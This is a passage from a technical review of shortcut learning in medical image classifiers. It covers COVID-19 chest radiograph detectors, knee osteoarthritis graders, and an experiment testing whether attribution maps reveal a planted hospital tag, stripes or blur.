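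The other technique was a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, alters images while a second learns to tell the altered images from real ones. The version used here trains two generators together, one to make negative films resemble the positive collection and the other to do the reverse. Training penalizes any change in a film that has gone through both generators, which keeps each altered film close to its original. Comparing a film before and after the alteration shows what distinguishes the two collections.

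The generators increased or decreased the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease. They also added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. But they learned from the films alone, without the detectors, so these changes show which differences the detectors could have used, not which ones they actually used. The team then ran the altered films through the detectors, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. The generators had therefore changed most of what the detectors relied on. Since the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, this test can't separate their contributions.

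To test how much the side markers affected the predictions, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative film and left the rest of each film unchanged. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film, enough to turn a chance of one in ten thousand into 99%. For the positive film, they fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of them lowered the positive film's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's odds more. These figures come from a single pair of films, so they don't measure the average effect of a marker.

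The team tested shoulder position in the same way. The shoulders tended to touch the top of the image in positive films and were slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold, and the attribution map highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

### Why the maps worked here

Side markers and arrows are about the easiest shortcuts to find with an attribution map. They are visible, compact and medically meaningless, so a highlighted marker is immediately suspicious, whereas it takes further reasoning to show that a highlighted diaphragm reflects a shortcut. The markers also appeared on the films that the team inspected.

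The investigators were also looking for a shortcut. They expected the way developers had gathered the data to encourage one, and they knew that Zech and colleagues had found hospital-specific tokens on chest films. Even so, Janizek told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of films and that problems "only become clear once you look at many images." The engineer imagined by Adebayo and colleagues does not start out suspecting a shortcut.

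The maps were less useful when the cues were less obvious. Ben Ahmed and colleagues had cropped their films to the lungs, which removed most of the lettering. They took a model that did badly on two new collections and trained it further on 80 films from each. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on one collection, which supplied only positive films, and from 12% to 94% on the other, which supplied only negative ones. The model may have learned to detect the disease, or it may only have learned to recognize the two new sources. The team tried to find out which with Grad-CAM, which produces coarser attribution maps, but the result was inconclusive.

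Harkness and colleagues had clinicians review 500 Grad-CAM maps from models trained on COVIDx. The maps often highlighted bone and soft tissue instead of the lungs, which gave reason to suspect a problem. But the team found the most specific suspected cause by looking through the films themselves. It was a disk-shaped marker that appeared consistently on COVID-19 films from one source.

Finding a shortcut that affects a whole dataset is also easier than catching a single wrong diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly attribution maps concentrated on the chest. They found that adding this measure to the model's confidence barely improved the detection of individual errors.

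### When the external test contains the shortcut

The half of the performance that remained on external films may still have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut can work on both training and external films. If men are more likely than women to be positive in both sets, for example, a detector that infers sex from the film will do better than guessing on each, without using any sign of infection.

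The team showed that networks trained to predict a patient's sex or the direction of the beam remained accurate on outside films. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both Dataset I and Dataset II. From this they conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share. The evidence is strongest for position, because moving the shoulders had changed a detector's output. For sex and beam direction, the results show that a network can extract the information, but not that these detectors used it.

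Reversing the sources is a more revealing test. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) trained four networks on positive films from COVIDx and negative films from BIMCV, a Valencian collection that contains both. On new films with the same arrangement, the networks found 84% to 94% of the positive cases. When the positive films came from BIMCV and the negative ones from COVIDx, they found 4% to 8%. The networks had learned to recognise the sources, since the reversal would have made little difference if they had recognised the disease.

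Overlap between the training and test data causes a related problem. In *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on a compilation called Qata-COV19 classified every BIMCV film as positive, with an AUC of 0.50, because all the BIMCV films in its training set were positive. A network trained on BIMCV had an AUC of 0.84 on Qata-COV19, which the paper presents as evidence of reliability. But the two datasets share positive films, so that test was not fully external and the 0.84 is probably too high.

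### Shortcuts that remain without the markers

Dhont and colleagues' attribution maps for networks trained on COVIDx often highlighted regions outside the lungs, including places where text appears. The researchers blacked out everything outside the lungs, including any markers there, and retrained the networks. Performance stayed about the same, high on COVIDx and poor on BIMCV.

They conclude that the problem came from overall differences in pixel values and not from text or symbols. This goes a little too far, because a retrained network can switch to a different shortcut. The result shows that the networks could do without the text, but not that the original ones ignored it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on Qata-COV19 and hid a box containing the lungs. The AUC was 0.998 both with and without the lungs. On BIMCV films, where one source supplied both classes,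 hiding the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.73 to 0.53. In compilations like Qata-COV19, the areas inside and outside the lungs each seem to contain enough information to identify the source. An attribution map can therefore be right that a network uses a marker, even though removing the marker doesn't fix the problem.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for two of the remaining cues, contrast and sharpness. They call these shortcuts intrinsic because signs of disease are themselves patterns of contrast and detail, so cropping cannot remove the cues. Their method tests the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest films into two halves and altered the sharpness of one. Because none of the films showed disease, a network that learned to tell the halves apart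 must have used sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way.

Each of these "detectives" then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 films from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which had collected positive and negative films at the same hospitals over the same months. The first check was that the detectives could not separate the two classes on the original films, where their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. The second was that they could separate the classes after the team altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, which they did perfectly.

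On COVIDx, the AUC was 0.84 for the sharpness detective and 0.81 for the contrast detective, so either property alone predicts the COVID-19 label fairly well. On three other collections, including BIMCV, the AUCs were close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.56. The poor results from Dataset II are consistent with this, because DeGrave and colleagues took only their positive films from BIMCV and took their negative ones from an older collection. The two collections came from the same region, but that was not enough to prevent the poor results. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative films.

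The team also trained a diagnostic model on each kind of data and tested both on the same three outside collections.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The two training sets differ in more than sharpness and contrast, so the table can't show how much of the drop those two properties caused. A detective also finds only the property its makers thought to alter. Neither detective came close to the COVIDx model's perfect internal score, so there may be other shortcuts that nobody has tested.

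## Knee collections: what a model can learn about the clinic

The main public collection of knee radiographs avoids the worst fault of the early COVID-19 datasets, in which the source of an image could coincide perfectly with the diagnosis. Its clinics recruited both people with knee osteoarthritis and people who were only at risk of it. A weaker association between the traces a clinic leaves in its images and the diagnosis can remain, and a network could still learn it.

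### The Osteoarthritis Initiative

The Osteoarthritis Initiative recruited 4,796 adults at four sites between 2004 and 2006. Davis, Harkey and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated knee osteoarthritis is associated with pre-radiographic degeneration of the extensor mechanism*, list the sites as Memorial Hospital of Rhode Island, the University of Maryland with Johns Hopkins, the University of Pittsburgh, and Ohio State University. Staff X-rayed both knees at the start and at yearly visits, with the participant standing and the knees bent at a fixed angle.

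Blinded central readers graded the films, so a clinic's tag is unlikely to predict the grade because of how that clinic's own readers grade. The tag could still predict the grade if the clinics differ in their patients, or in image quality that affects what a reader can see.

The images and grades are public, which has made this the usual training set for knee models. Sangula and Ibrahim (2026), in *OsteoNet-X*, note that most of the knee osteoarthritis studies they summarise use public datasets such as this one and the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study (MOST). The grading program MediAI-OA was trained on 44,193 of the Initiative's radiographs, according to *Assessment of a novel deep learning-based software developed for automatic feature extraction* (2023). Many other developers use a subset of 8,260 single-knee images from 4,130 people, already cropped to the joint and brought to a common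 scale.

That subset contains at least one small spurious signal that nobody planted. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Base Data Augmentation Methods*, Prezja, Annala and colleagues (2023) found that some images had black and white reversed, and corrected them before training. They counted 189 reversed images among the 4,748 knees with grade 0 or 1 (4.0%) and 77 among the 3,512 with a higher grade (2.2%). Reversal was therefore weak evidence of a healthy knee, though it has nothing to do with the joint. On its own, it would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

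### Naming the clinic from the film

Other traces of the clinic are much stronger. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained ResNet18, a small standard convolutional network, to identify which clinical centre had produced each of the Initiative's films. It was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four centres of equal size. The team also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between centres, and concluded that a network could use the centre as a shortcut for predicting outcomes.

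Their results show that such a shortcut is possible, because a model can identify the centre from the film and the centre helps predict the outcome. Whether any osteoarthritis model takes the shortcut is a separate question, as it was for pneumonia. A network trained to grade knees can do well by examining the joint, without learning the differences between centres that a network trained to name the centre has to find. The 95% accuracy also doesn't show which cue the network used to identify the centre. It could be lettering, the edge of the X-ray beam, the detector's processing, or the way staff positioned the knee.

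A grading model could gain more from recognising the centre if osteoarthritis rates differed more between centres. Suppose that four equally large centres had osteoarthritis in 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of their knees. With these invented rates, ranking every knee by its centre alone would give an AUC of about 0.56. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a grader that separated grades 0 and 1 from the rest with an AUC of 0.98 on the Initiative's films. If the centres differ no more than in the example, the joint is far more informative than the centre.

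Knowing which centre an image came from can help a model more when it predicts a patient's future than when it grades the current disease. A radiograph is weaker evidence of later surgery than of the current grade, and surgery also depends on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and access to care. In *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*, Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026) say they think part of what their knee replacement model learned is a signal about the health system that produced the data.

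The Initiative's data identify the centres, so researchers could test a grading model for this shortcut directly. They could leave one centre out of the training set, or match diseased and healthy knees by centre, as Badgeley and colleagues matched hip films by scanner.

### The search for a natural hospital tag

No published study appears to have shown that a knee model depends on a hospital tag already on its radiographs. In the known case, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag themselves.

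Salman and colleagues came closest to testing for such reliance. They used radiographs of patients at Emory, a US institution, who were about to have one knee replaced, and trained a network to predict whether the other knee would also need replacement within five years. Before training, they blacked out the border of each image and ran software to remove bright marks that looked like text. The software missed some marks, and 18.5% of the 1,216 processed test images still had something resembling a marker, though some of these were bright edges of bone.

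Using only front views, the network had an AUC of 0.837. Removing every remaining mark lowered the AUC by about 0.001, so this network gained almost nothing from the marks. But only a minority of the training images carried them. Automated scans found marks on 26.4% of a sample before the software ran, and on 16.7% of a smaller sample of finished images. A network trained on films that all carried a tag might rely on it more. All the films came from one institution, and the archive does not record the site or scanner, so the study could not test for a hospital shortcut.

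Next, the team covered the joint, and the AUC fell only to 0.800. When they covered everything except the joint, it fell to 0.802. Neither drop was statistically significant. Much of the useful information was therefore available both inside and outside the joint. The information outside is not necessarily spurious, because poor leg alignment and high body weight make a second replacement more likely, and both may show in the surrounding bone and soft tissue.

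Prezja and colleagues ran a similar test with KL grades. They cut the joint out of the Initiative's images, joined the strips above and below it, and trained a new network on the joined images. Its AUC was above 0.70 for identifying grade 0 and above 0.88 for grade 4. They took this as evidence of potential confounding regions, meaning parts of the image that predict the grade without showing the disease.

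With the joint removed, the network's overall accuracy was 42.7%, only slightly better than the roughly 39% it would get by answering "grade 0" every time. Attribution maps highlighted what looked like the outline of the kneecap and a texture that the team associated with wear, perhaps from age, but no lettering. Severe osteoarthritis may also change the bone beyond the part that the team removed, in which case some of the signal for grade 4 was genuine. A network that saw only the joint reached 62.3% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the whole image, so the surroundings added little.

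### A commercial grader and mirrored knees

Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*, tested a commercial grader with regulatory clearance in the United States and Europe. They mirrored knee films so that a left knee looked like a right one, and compared the tool's KL grades for the two versions. Mirroring does not change the disease, so the grades should agree.

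The tool's grades for the same knee shown in two orientations disagreed for 20% to 22% of a validation set of 50 patients, and for 13.6% of a clinical cohort of 8,273 patients. Yet the tool's accuracy on the validation set was not significantly different from that of senior radiologists, and the team found no evidence of age or sex bias in the cohort. A grader can therefore be reasonably accurate on average even when some of its grades depend on the knee's orientation.

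The paper's title attributes the inconsistency to human bias in the training labels. That may be right, but mirroring the images cannot establish the cause. An ordinary convolutional network may produce slightly different outputs for mirror images even if its training labels are unbiased, and a slight difference can move a borderline knee into another grade. Mirroring also reverses any side marker or lettering left on the film, and that reversal, rather than the anatomy, may cause the grade to change.

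This is a different fault from a hospital shortcut, because mirroring a film doesn't change which hospital it came from. A tool that relied on the scanner could still give both versions the same grade and pass the test, and failing the test wouldn't show that a tool had used the hospital.

Prezja and colleagues mirrored every right knee to look like a left one before training. Ullah and Kim (2026), in *VL-OrdinalFormer*, averaged a grading model's outputs over the original image, its mirror image and two slightly rotated copies. Both methods reduce a model's dependence on whether a knee is left or right, but neither removes the traces a clinic leaves in the image.

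### Heat maps as reassurance

Papers on knee models often present attribution maps as evidence that a model uses the right part of the film. In one of the more candid examples, *Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning* (2020), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a grading model on films from a Korean hospital without cropping them closely to the joint. They published one map for each grade, always from a film that the model had graded correctly.

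The maps for grades 0, 3 and 4 highlighted the joint. The map for grade 1 highlighted only its outer side, and the map for grade 2 did not highlight the joint at all. Grade 2 was also the hardest to recognise, with an AUC of 0.69. Kim and colleagues took the first three maps as a sign that the network could find the joint without help, and the other two as a sign that grades 1 and 2 are difficult to diagnose from the raw image. But the network had correctly graded the film used for the grade 2 map, so that map could equally be a sign of a shortcut, and one map is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

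Another result from the same study shows why a shortcut might help. When the team gave the model each patient's age, sex, body mass index and history of diabetes and high blood pressure, its AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for grade 2 and from 0.91 to 0.97 for grade 0. A KL grade describes only what is on the film, so it doesn't take these details into account. They improved the predictions because they are associated with the grade, as a hospital tag can be.

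Recent papers draw firmer conclusions from their maps. Ullah and Kim write that their maps show the model relying on meaningful signs of disease "rather than spurious background artifacts". Their films came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and were cropped close to the joint, which left little background for a map to highlight. They chose representative films for each grade and reported no test that altered the background. The paper also describes its data split inconsistently, once as by patient and once as by image. A split by image could put a patient's left knee in the training set and the right knee from the same film in the test set, with traces of the same clinic on both.

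Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AGE-Net*, present maps that concentrate on joint-space narrowing as the disease gets worse, and conclude that the model precisely isolates the relevant signs. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues describe maps centred on the edges of the joint and osteophytes. Later papers also repeat this kind of evidence. *Clinically integrated multi-modal transformer framework with cross-modal gated fusion and clinical nomogram* (2026) says that an earlier model's maps "confirmed" its focus on the joint space, while rightly criticising that model for lacking an external test.

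These maps are consistent with sound grading, but a highlighted joint does not rule out a contribution from elsewhere in the image, or from scanner traces within the joint's own pixels. Salman and colleagues measured how much of the attribution in their maps fell within a joint region covering 25% of the image. The share was 37.8% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for integrated gradients. Both methods therefore emphasised the joint, yet covering that region reduced the network's AUC by only 0.037.

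### Tests at other hospitals

An external test measures whether the grades remain accurate when the clinics change, which a map cannot do. Earlier knee studies often trained models on one large US research collection and tested them on another. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues cite a 2018 model trained on MOST that graded 66.7% of the Osteoarthritis Initiative's knees correctly. Two models from 2026 were tested across a larger change, from the Initiative's films to those of hospitals in Asia.

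In *KneeFS-Net*, Alam, Mahi and colleagues (2026) tested their model on 271 knees from a university hospital in Dhaka and on 1,000 knees from 219 centres across Bangladesh. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues tested their model, KL-FuseNet, on 2,295 knees from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Both teams first ran their models without retraining.

The main measure in both papers is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

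kappa = 1 − (average squared error in grades) / (average squared difference if the model's and readers' grades were paired at random)

The second quantity depends on the mix of grades. If a hospital has mostly mild cases, random pairs differ little and kappa falls, even when the model's errors are no larger. Kappa rises when there are many severe cases. The last column of the table gives the approximate kappa expected if the model's average error stayed the same size as on the Initiative's films and only the mix of grades changed.

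| Model and test films | Exact grade correct | Kappa | Kappa expected from the mix of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| KneeFS-Net, Osteoarthritis Initiative | 70.3% | 0.863 | |
| KneeFS-Net, Dhaka hospital | 67.9% | 0.803 | 0.81 |
| KneeFS-Net, 219 centres | 53.6% | 0.656 | 0.78 |
| KL-FuseNet, Osteoarthritis Initiative | 70.3% | 0.881 | |
| KL-FuseNet, Guangzhou hospital | 69.7% | 0.916 | 0.92 |

In Dhaka, kappa fell by 0.06, nearly all of it because the cases were milder. In Guangzhou, kappa rose because a larger share of the cases was severe. Neither model made noticeably larger errors at these hospitals than on the Initiative's films. Only the drop across the 219 centres is clearly more than the mix of grades can explain.

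The two single-hospital results make it unlikely that either model obtained most of its original score by recognising the Initiative's clinics. A model that had done so should have performed badly in Dhaka or Guangzhou, where those clinics' traces were absent, but neither model did.

The two tests could have missed a smaller shortcut. The Dhaka sample is compatible with a true accuracy from 62% to 73%, so a loss of several points could go undetected. The Guangzhou films were probably easier than average, because the team kept only the 2,295 of 3,162 films that two readers had independently given the same grade. That selection may have offset some loss of accuracy from the change of hospital. Neither test would detect a cue that works at every hospital, such as bone texture associated with age.

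These tests also provide little evidence about hospital tags. Alam and colleagues used software to remove text from the Bangladeshi films, and Alkhatatbeh and colleagues removed identifying text from the Chinese ones. Removing the text protects patients, but as a result neither test measured how a model would respond to a tag on an ordinary clinical film.

The drop across the 219 centres has several possible causes. Alam and colleagues describe most of those films as grainier and noisier than the Initiative's, with varying scale and frequent artifacts, but they did not test whether this caused the errors. The patients were also younger, with a mean age of 43 against 64 in the Initiative, and a model that had learned to associate signs of age with osteoarthritis might misclassify their films. The test cannot distinguish these causes from a shortcut based on the original clinics.

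Both teams then trained their models further on local films. KL-FuseNet's accuracy on a held-out part of the Guangzhou collection rose from 66.1% to 80.0%. This was now an internal test, and the model may have learned the local readers' conventions as well as the appearance of local films. A hospital tag could not have helped it, though, because every film came from the same hospital and X-ray system.

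That reassurance does not apply to the 219 centres. With local training, KneeFS-Net's kappa there rose from 0.656 to 0.823. The team separated patients between the training and test sets, but did not mention separating centres when describing the split. If disease is more severe at some centres than at others, the model could have learned to recognise those centres. Holding out whole centres would show how much of the improvement carries over to a new centre.

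Some tests described as external are harder to interpret. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *OA-HybridCNN (OHC)*, trained a model on one collection from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and tested it on another. Accuracy was 91.8% on the second collection, higher than the 87.4% in cross-validation on the first. The paper's data description identifies the collections by their Kaggle titles, not by hospital, so the two may share clinics or even patients.

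Alkhatatbeh and colleagues misquote the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, saying that the AUC fell from 0.93 on internal films to 0.73 on external ones. Both figures are for films from hospitals that had supplied training data. The 0.93 is for the Mount Sinai and NIH films pooled, and the 0.73 is for the NIH films alone.

Collecting films from more hospitals does not by itself prevent shortcuts. *Deep learning in gonarthrosis classification* (2025) describes a knee dataset from three hospitals and eight X-ray machines, and presents this variety as a way to reduce bias. Variety can make a model less dependent on how one machine's images look. But if the three hospitals see different proportions of severe disease, pooling their films also makes the hospital a predictor of severity, as it was for pneumonia.

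## The implanted hospital tag: design and results

The attribution maps in knee papers are hard to judge because nobody knows what the models rely on. Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. They wanted to know whether explanations would lead their imagined engineer, who knows nothing about the hospital tag, to discover it.

Earlier evidence was mixed on whether explanations help people find a model's faults. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used an explanation method to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and DeGrave and colleagues later found that COVID-19 classifiers relied on side markers in radiographs. In other experiments, people struggled to find a model's faults using explanations. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the successes often involved a signal that the investigators already knew or suspected,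 so they tested known and unknown signals separately.

### The films and the planted signals

The knee models assigned one of the five KL grades. Adebayo and colleagues used 5,778 knee images for training, 826 for validation (tuning the models) and 1,656 for testing. They ran parallel experiments on hand radiographs, which the models sorted into five stages of childhood bone development, and on photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand radiographs came from a 2017 competition, with 12,282 used for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing.

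The knee images came from Chen's public *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Dataset* (2018), which draws on the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The dataset serves two tasks, finding the joints in a film and grading them, and Adebayo and colleagues do not say whether their images were whole films or crops. They were probably crops, because the three sets total 8,260 images, exactly the size of the cropped subset of the Initiative's images that many developers use. *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* confirms that this subset is Chen's.

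Adebayo and colleagues therefore pasted their tag onto images already cropped to the joint, a step that removes most lettering. Their experiment tests explanation methods. It does not measure how often hospital tags appear in the images given to knee models, and they would seldom appear in films cropped this closely.

They planted three signals, each in separate models:

- a hospital tag, which read "MGH" on the hand films
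- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blur applied to the background of the image.

They class the blur as non-visible, since a person looking at the film would probably not notice it.

Each signal marked a single class, called the aligned class. This was grade 2 for the knees and the stage before puberty for the hands. The researchers added the signal to every training image in the aligned class and to no others, then trained the network in the usual way. The tag identified grade 2 perfectly in the training images and was much easier to detect than a small osteophyte, so the network could learn to rely on it without being instructed to.

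Grade 2 is the diagnostic threshold for osteoarthritis, so in a clinic, a model with this fault would diagnose the disease in a healthy knee if the radiograph carried the tag. It would also report a severely damaged knee with the tag as a mild case.

Because the tag matches the grade perfectly, the network also learns that a knee without a tag is never grade 2, a side effect the paper does not discuss. On untagged films it should hardly ever predict grade 2, although 2,175 of the 8,260 knees (26%) have that grade. An engineer with a set of graded, untagged films could notice this without an explanation method. A natural tag would probably be harder to detect this way. In the example of North and South, the tag only shifts the odds of osteoarthritis, so no grade would disappear completely from the model's predictions.

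### Checking that a model relies on the signal

Training on tagged films makes it likely that a network uses the tag, but does not guarantee it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured each model's reliance with a *spurious score*. They took films without the signal, set aside those that the model already assigned to the aligned class, and added the signal to the rest. The score is the share of these films that then move into the aligned class. If *j* is the aligned class,

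spurious score = P(answer with the signal = *j*, given that the answer without it ≠ *j*)

Suppose a model grades 1,000 untagged knees and gives only 10 of them grade 2. The researchers paste the tag onto the other 990, and 940 of these change to grade 2. The score is 940/990, or 0.95. A model that grades by the joint might give grade 2 to 260 of the untagged knees. If adding the tag changed 37 of the other 740 to grade 2, the score would be 37/740, or 0.05.

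A model counted as *spurious* (called faulty below) if its score was above 0.85 for one of the planted signals, and as *normal* if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The researchers trained five models of each kind from different random starting points and averaged the results. They used two designs, a small six-layer network and the much larger, standard ResNet-50.

Models with scores between 0.1 and 0.85 belong to neither group, though a model that learned a natural shortcut could easily score in that range. The experiment compares models that rely almost completely on the tag with models that hardly use it, which should make the fault as easy to detect as possible. An explanation method that fails here will probably fail on weaker shortcuts too, but success may not carry over to them.

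In the conference version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues point out that they can rule out a "normal" model's reliance on only the three spurious signals they planted, and that the data may contain others. Koback and colleagues could identify the clinic from the Initiative's films, so a knee model might use traces of the clinic and still be classed as normal.

The reversal of black and white in some images is a natural candidate for a shortcut, but it is probably even weaker than it first looked. Prezja and colleagues counted 189 reversed images in grades 0 and 1 and 77 in the higher grades, but the earlier *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* gives 112 and 77 for the same collection. Since 112 and 77 add up to 189, the later paper probably reported the total by mistake. With the earlier counts, 2.4% of images in the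 milder group and 2.2% in the higher-grade group are reversed, so reversal would be almost useless to a model.

### Which maps the measures compare

The researchers had a faulty model, a normal model, and two versions of each film, so they could compare attribution maps in several ways. They defined three main measures and a variant of the third. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the planted signal.

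| Measure | First map | Second map | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Faulty model, film with the signal | Ideal map | The method finds a signal that the user knows about |
| CCM (cause-for-concern measure) | Faulty model, film without the signal | Normal model, same film | The method gives no warning of an unknown signal |
| FAM (false alarm measure) | Normal model, film with the signal | Faulty model, same film | The method may make a normal model look faulty |
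| FAM-GT (false alarm, ground truth) | Normal model, film with the signal | Ideal map | The normal model appears to use the signal |

A good method would have a high K-SSD and low values for the other measures. The second measure's name is confusing, because a high "cause for concern" means the user sees little reason for concern.

All four measures use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. The standard form computes a score in each small window of the two images and averages the scores:

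SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is large when the same pixels are bright in both. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0. If a window is black in both maps, only the constants remain and that window scores 1. Shared dark areas can therefore raise the similarity score of two maps that highlight different things.

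As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. In support, they report that pairs of random noise images score below 0.00023 and pairs of natural images below 0.005. These scores for unrelated pictures don't establish what to expect from two maps of the same knee, which may both trace the same edges of bone even if the models behind them use different features.

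### Results for the knee maps

The experiment used four attribution methods, all based on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The plain gradient method maps this sensitivity directly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 copies of the film with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a black image to the film. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions as it works backwards through the network.

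| Knee films | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: K-SSD | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Tag: CCM | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Tag: FAM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Tag: FAM-GT | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Blur: K-SSD | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Blur: CCM | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Blur: FAM | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

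When the film carried the tag and the model used it, three of the methods produced maps that scored about 0.5 for similarity to the ideal map, and guided backpropagation scored 0.76. The paper concludes that attribution maps can reveal a visible signal to someone who knows about it. The knee results support this conclusion least, since K-SSD ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the hands and from 0.71 to 0.88 on the dogs.

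A highlighted tag is evidence of a fault only if a normal model's maps highlight it less clearly. The first and fourth rows of the table allow this comparison because both measure similarity to the ideal map on tagged films. For the plain gradient, the faulty models scored 0.51 and the normal ones 0.42. The gap was 0.06 for integrated gradients and 0.13 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.01 for SmoothGrad, which is less than the standard error of either SmoothGrad score. By this measure, SmoothGrad highlighted the tag equally whether or not the model used it.

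The plain gradient did even worse on the dog photographs, where the normal models' maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the faulty models' maps were (0.71). The separation was clearest on the hand films, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.21.

Adebayo and colleagues infer from the high FAM-GT values that the methods "seem to attribute to the spurious signal" even when the model does not rely on it. They may be right, but SSIM cannot confirm it, because the ideal map is black almost everywhere. A map with large dark areas will resemble it to some extent even if the tag is dark too. For the same reason, a K-SSD of 0.5 does not mean that the map highlights half the tag. The map could highlight the whole tag and score lower because it also highlights the joint.

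The paper also notes that FAM is usually higher than CCM, and concludes that the maps are more prone to false alarms than to useful warnings. FAM is indeed higher for all four methods in the knee results with the tag. But both measures are average similarities, not alarm rates, so the comparison shows only that the normal and faulty models' maps were more alike on tagged films than on untagged ones. This is still disappointing, because the two models behave most differently on tagged films.

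### Blur and stripes

With the blur, K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.31, so the maps would give little help even to a user who knew about the blur. Adebayo and colleagues say this agrees with 2021 work by Zhou and colleagues, who also found attribution methods ineffective for non-visible signals.

The blur result may make the maps look somewhat worse than they are. The ideal map marks the whole area that the researchers blurred, but a network might recognise the blur from a few edges within it. An attribution map that correctly highlighted only those edges would get a low score. This is a smaller problem for a tag, which covers much less of the image. But even if a map correctly highlights a few edges in the background, an engineer could not tell from them that the background was blurred.

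An unexplained discrepancy in the appendix also affects confidence in the blur figures. For hand films with blur, one table gives K-SSD values of 0.13 to 0.21, while another gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for "SISM-GT", a measure the paper does not define. The label could stand for a spurious image and a spurious model compared with the ground truth. If so, it is the same measure as K-SSD, and the two tables contradict each other. The paper gives SISM-GT values only for hand films, so no second set of values conflicts with the knee figures.

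For the stripes, Adebayo and colleagues report findings similar to those for the tag on all three tasks, but they give no separate figures for the knee.

### Would two normal models differ as much?

CCM is the measure closest to the engineer's position, because it simulates a user who does not know about the tag and sees only films without it. The knee figures do not support the conclusion Adebayo and colleagues draw from CCM, that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Three of the four values are between 0.32 and 0.35, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the faulty models' maps differed from the normal models' maps. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.66, produced moderately similar maps.

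The conclusion may still be right, because the engineer has only one model. She cannot compare its map with a normal model's, so she would have to recognise the map as abnormal on its own. Training a second model for comparison might not help. Maps from two networks can differ just because the networks started from different random numbers, so a difference points to a fault only if it is larger than the starting numbers alone would cause.

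Checking this requires comparing the normal models with each other, which the paper does not report. The study already had five normal models, which make ten pairs. The average similarity within those pairs would have shown how much of the difference in CCM came from the tag.

Research on chest films suggests that attribution maps ordinarily vary a lot between training runs. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, trained the same network design twice on the same data and compared the attribution maps. They did this for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and for pneumonia. With SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.176 for pneumothorax and 0.270 for pneumonia. The plain gradient and integrated gradients also stayed below 0.5 on both tasks. Guided backpropagation was below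 0.5 for pneumothorax but above it for pneumonia.

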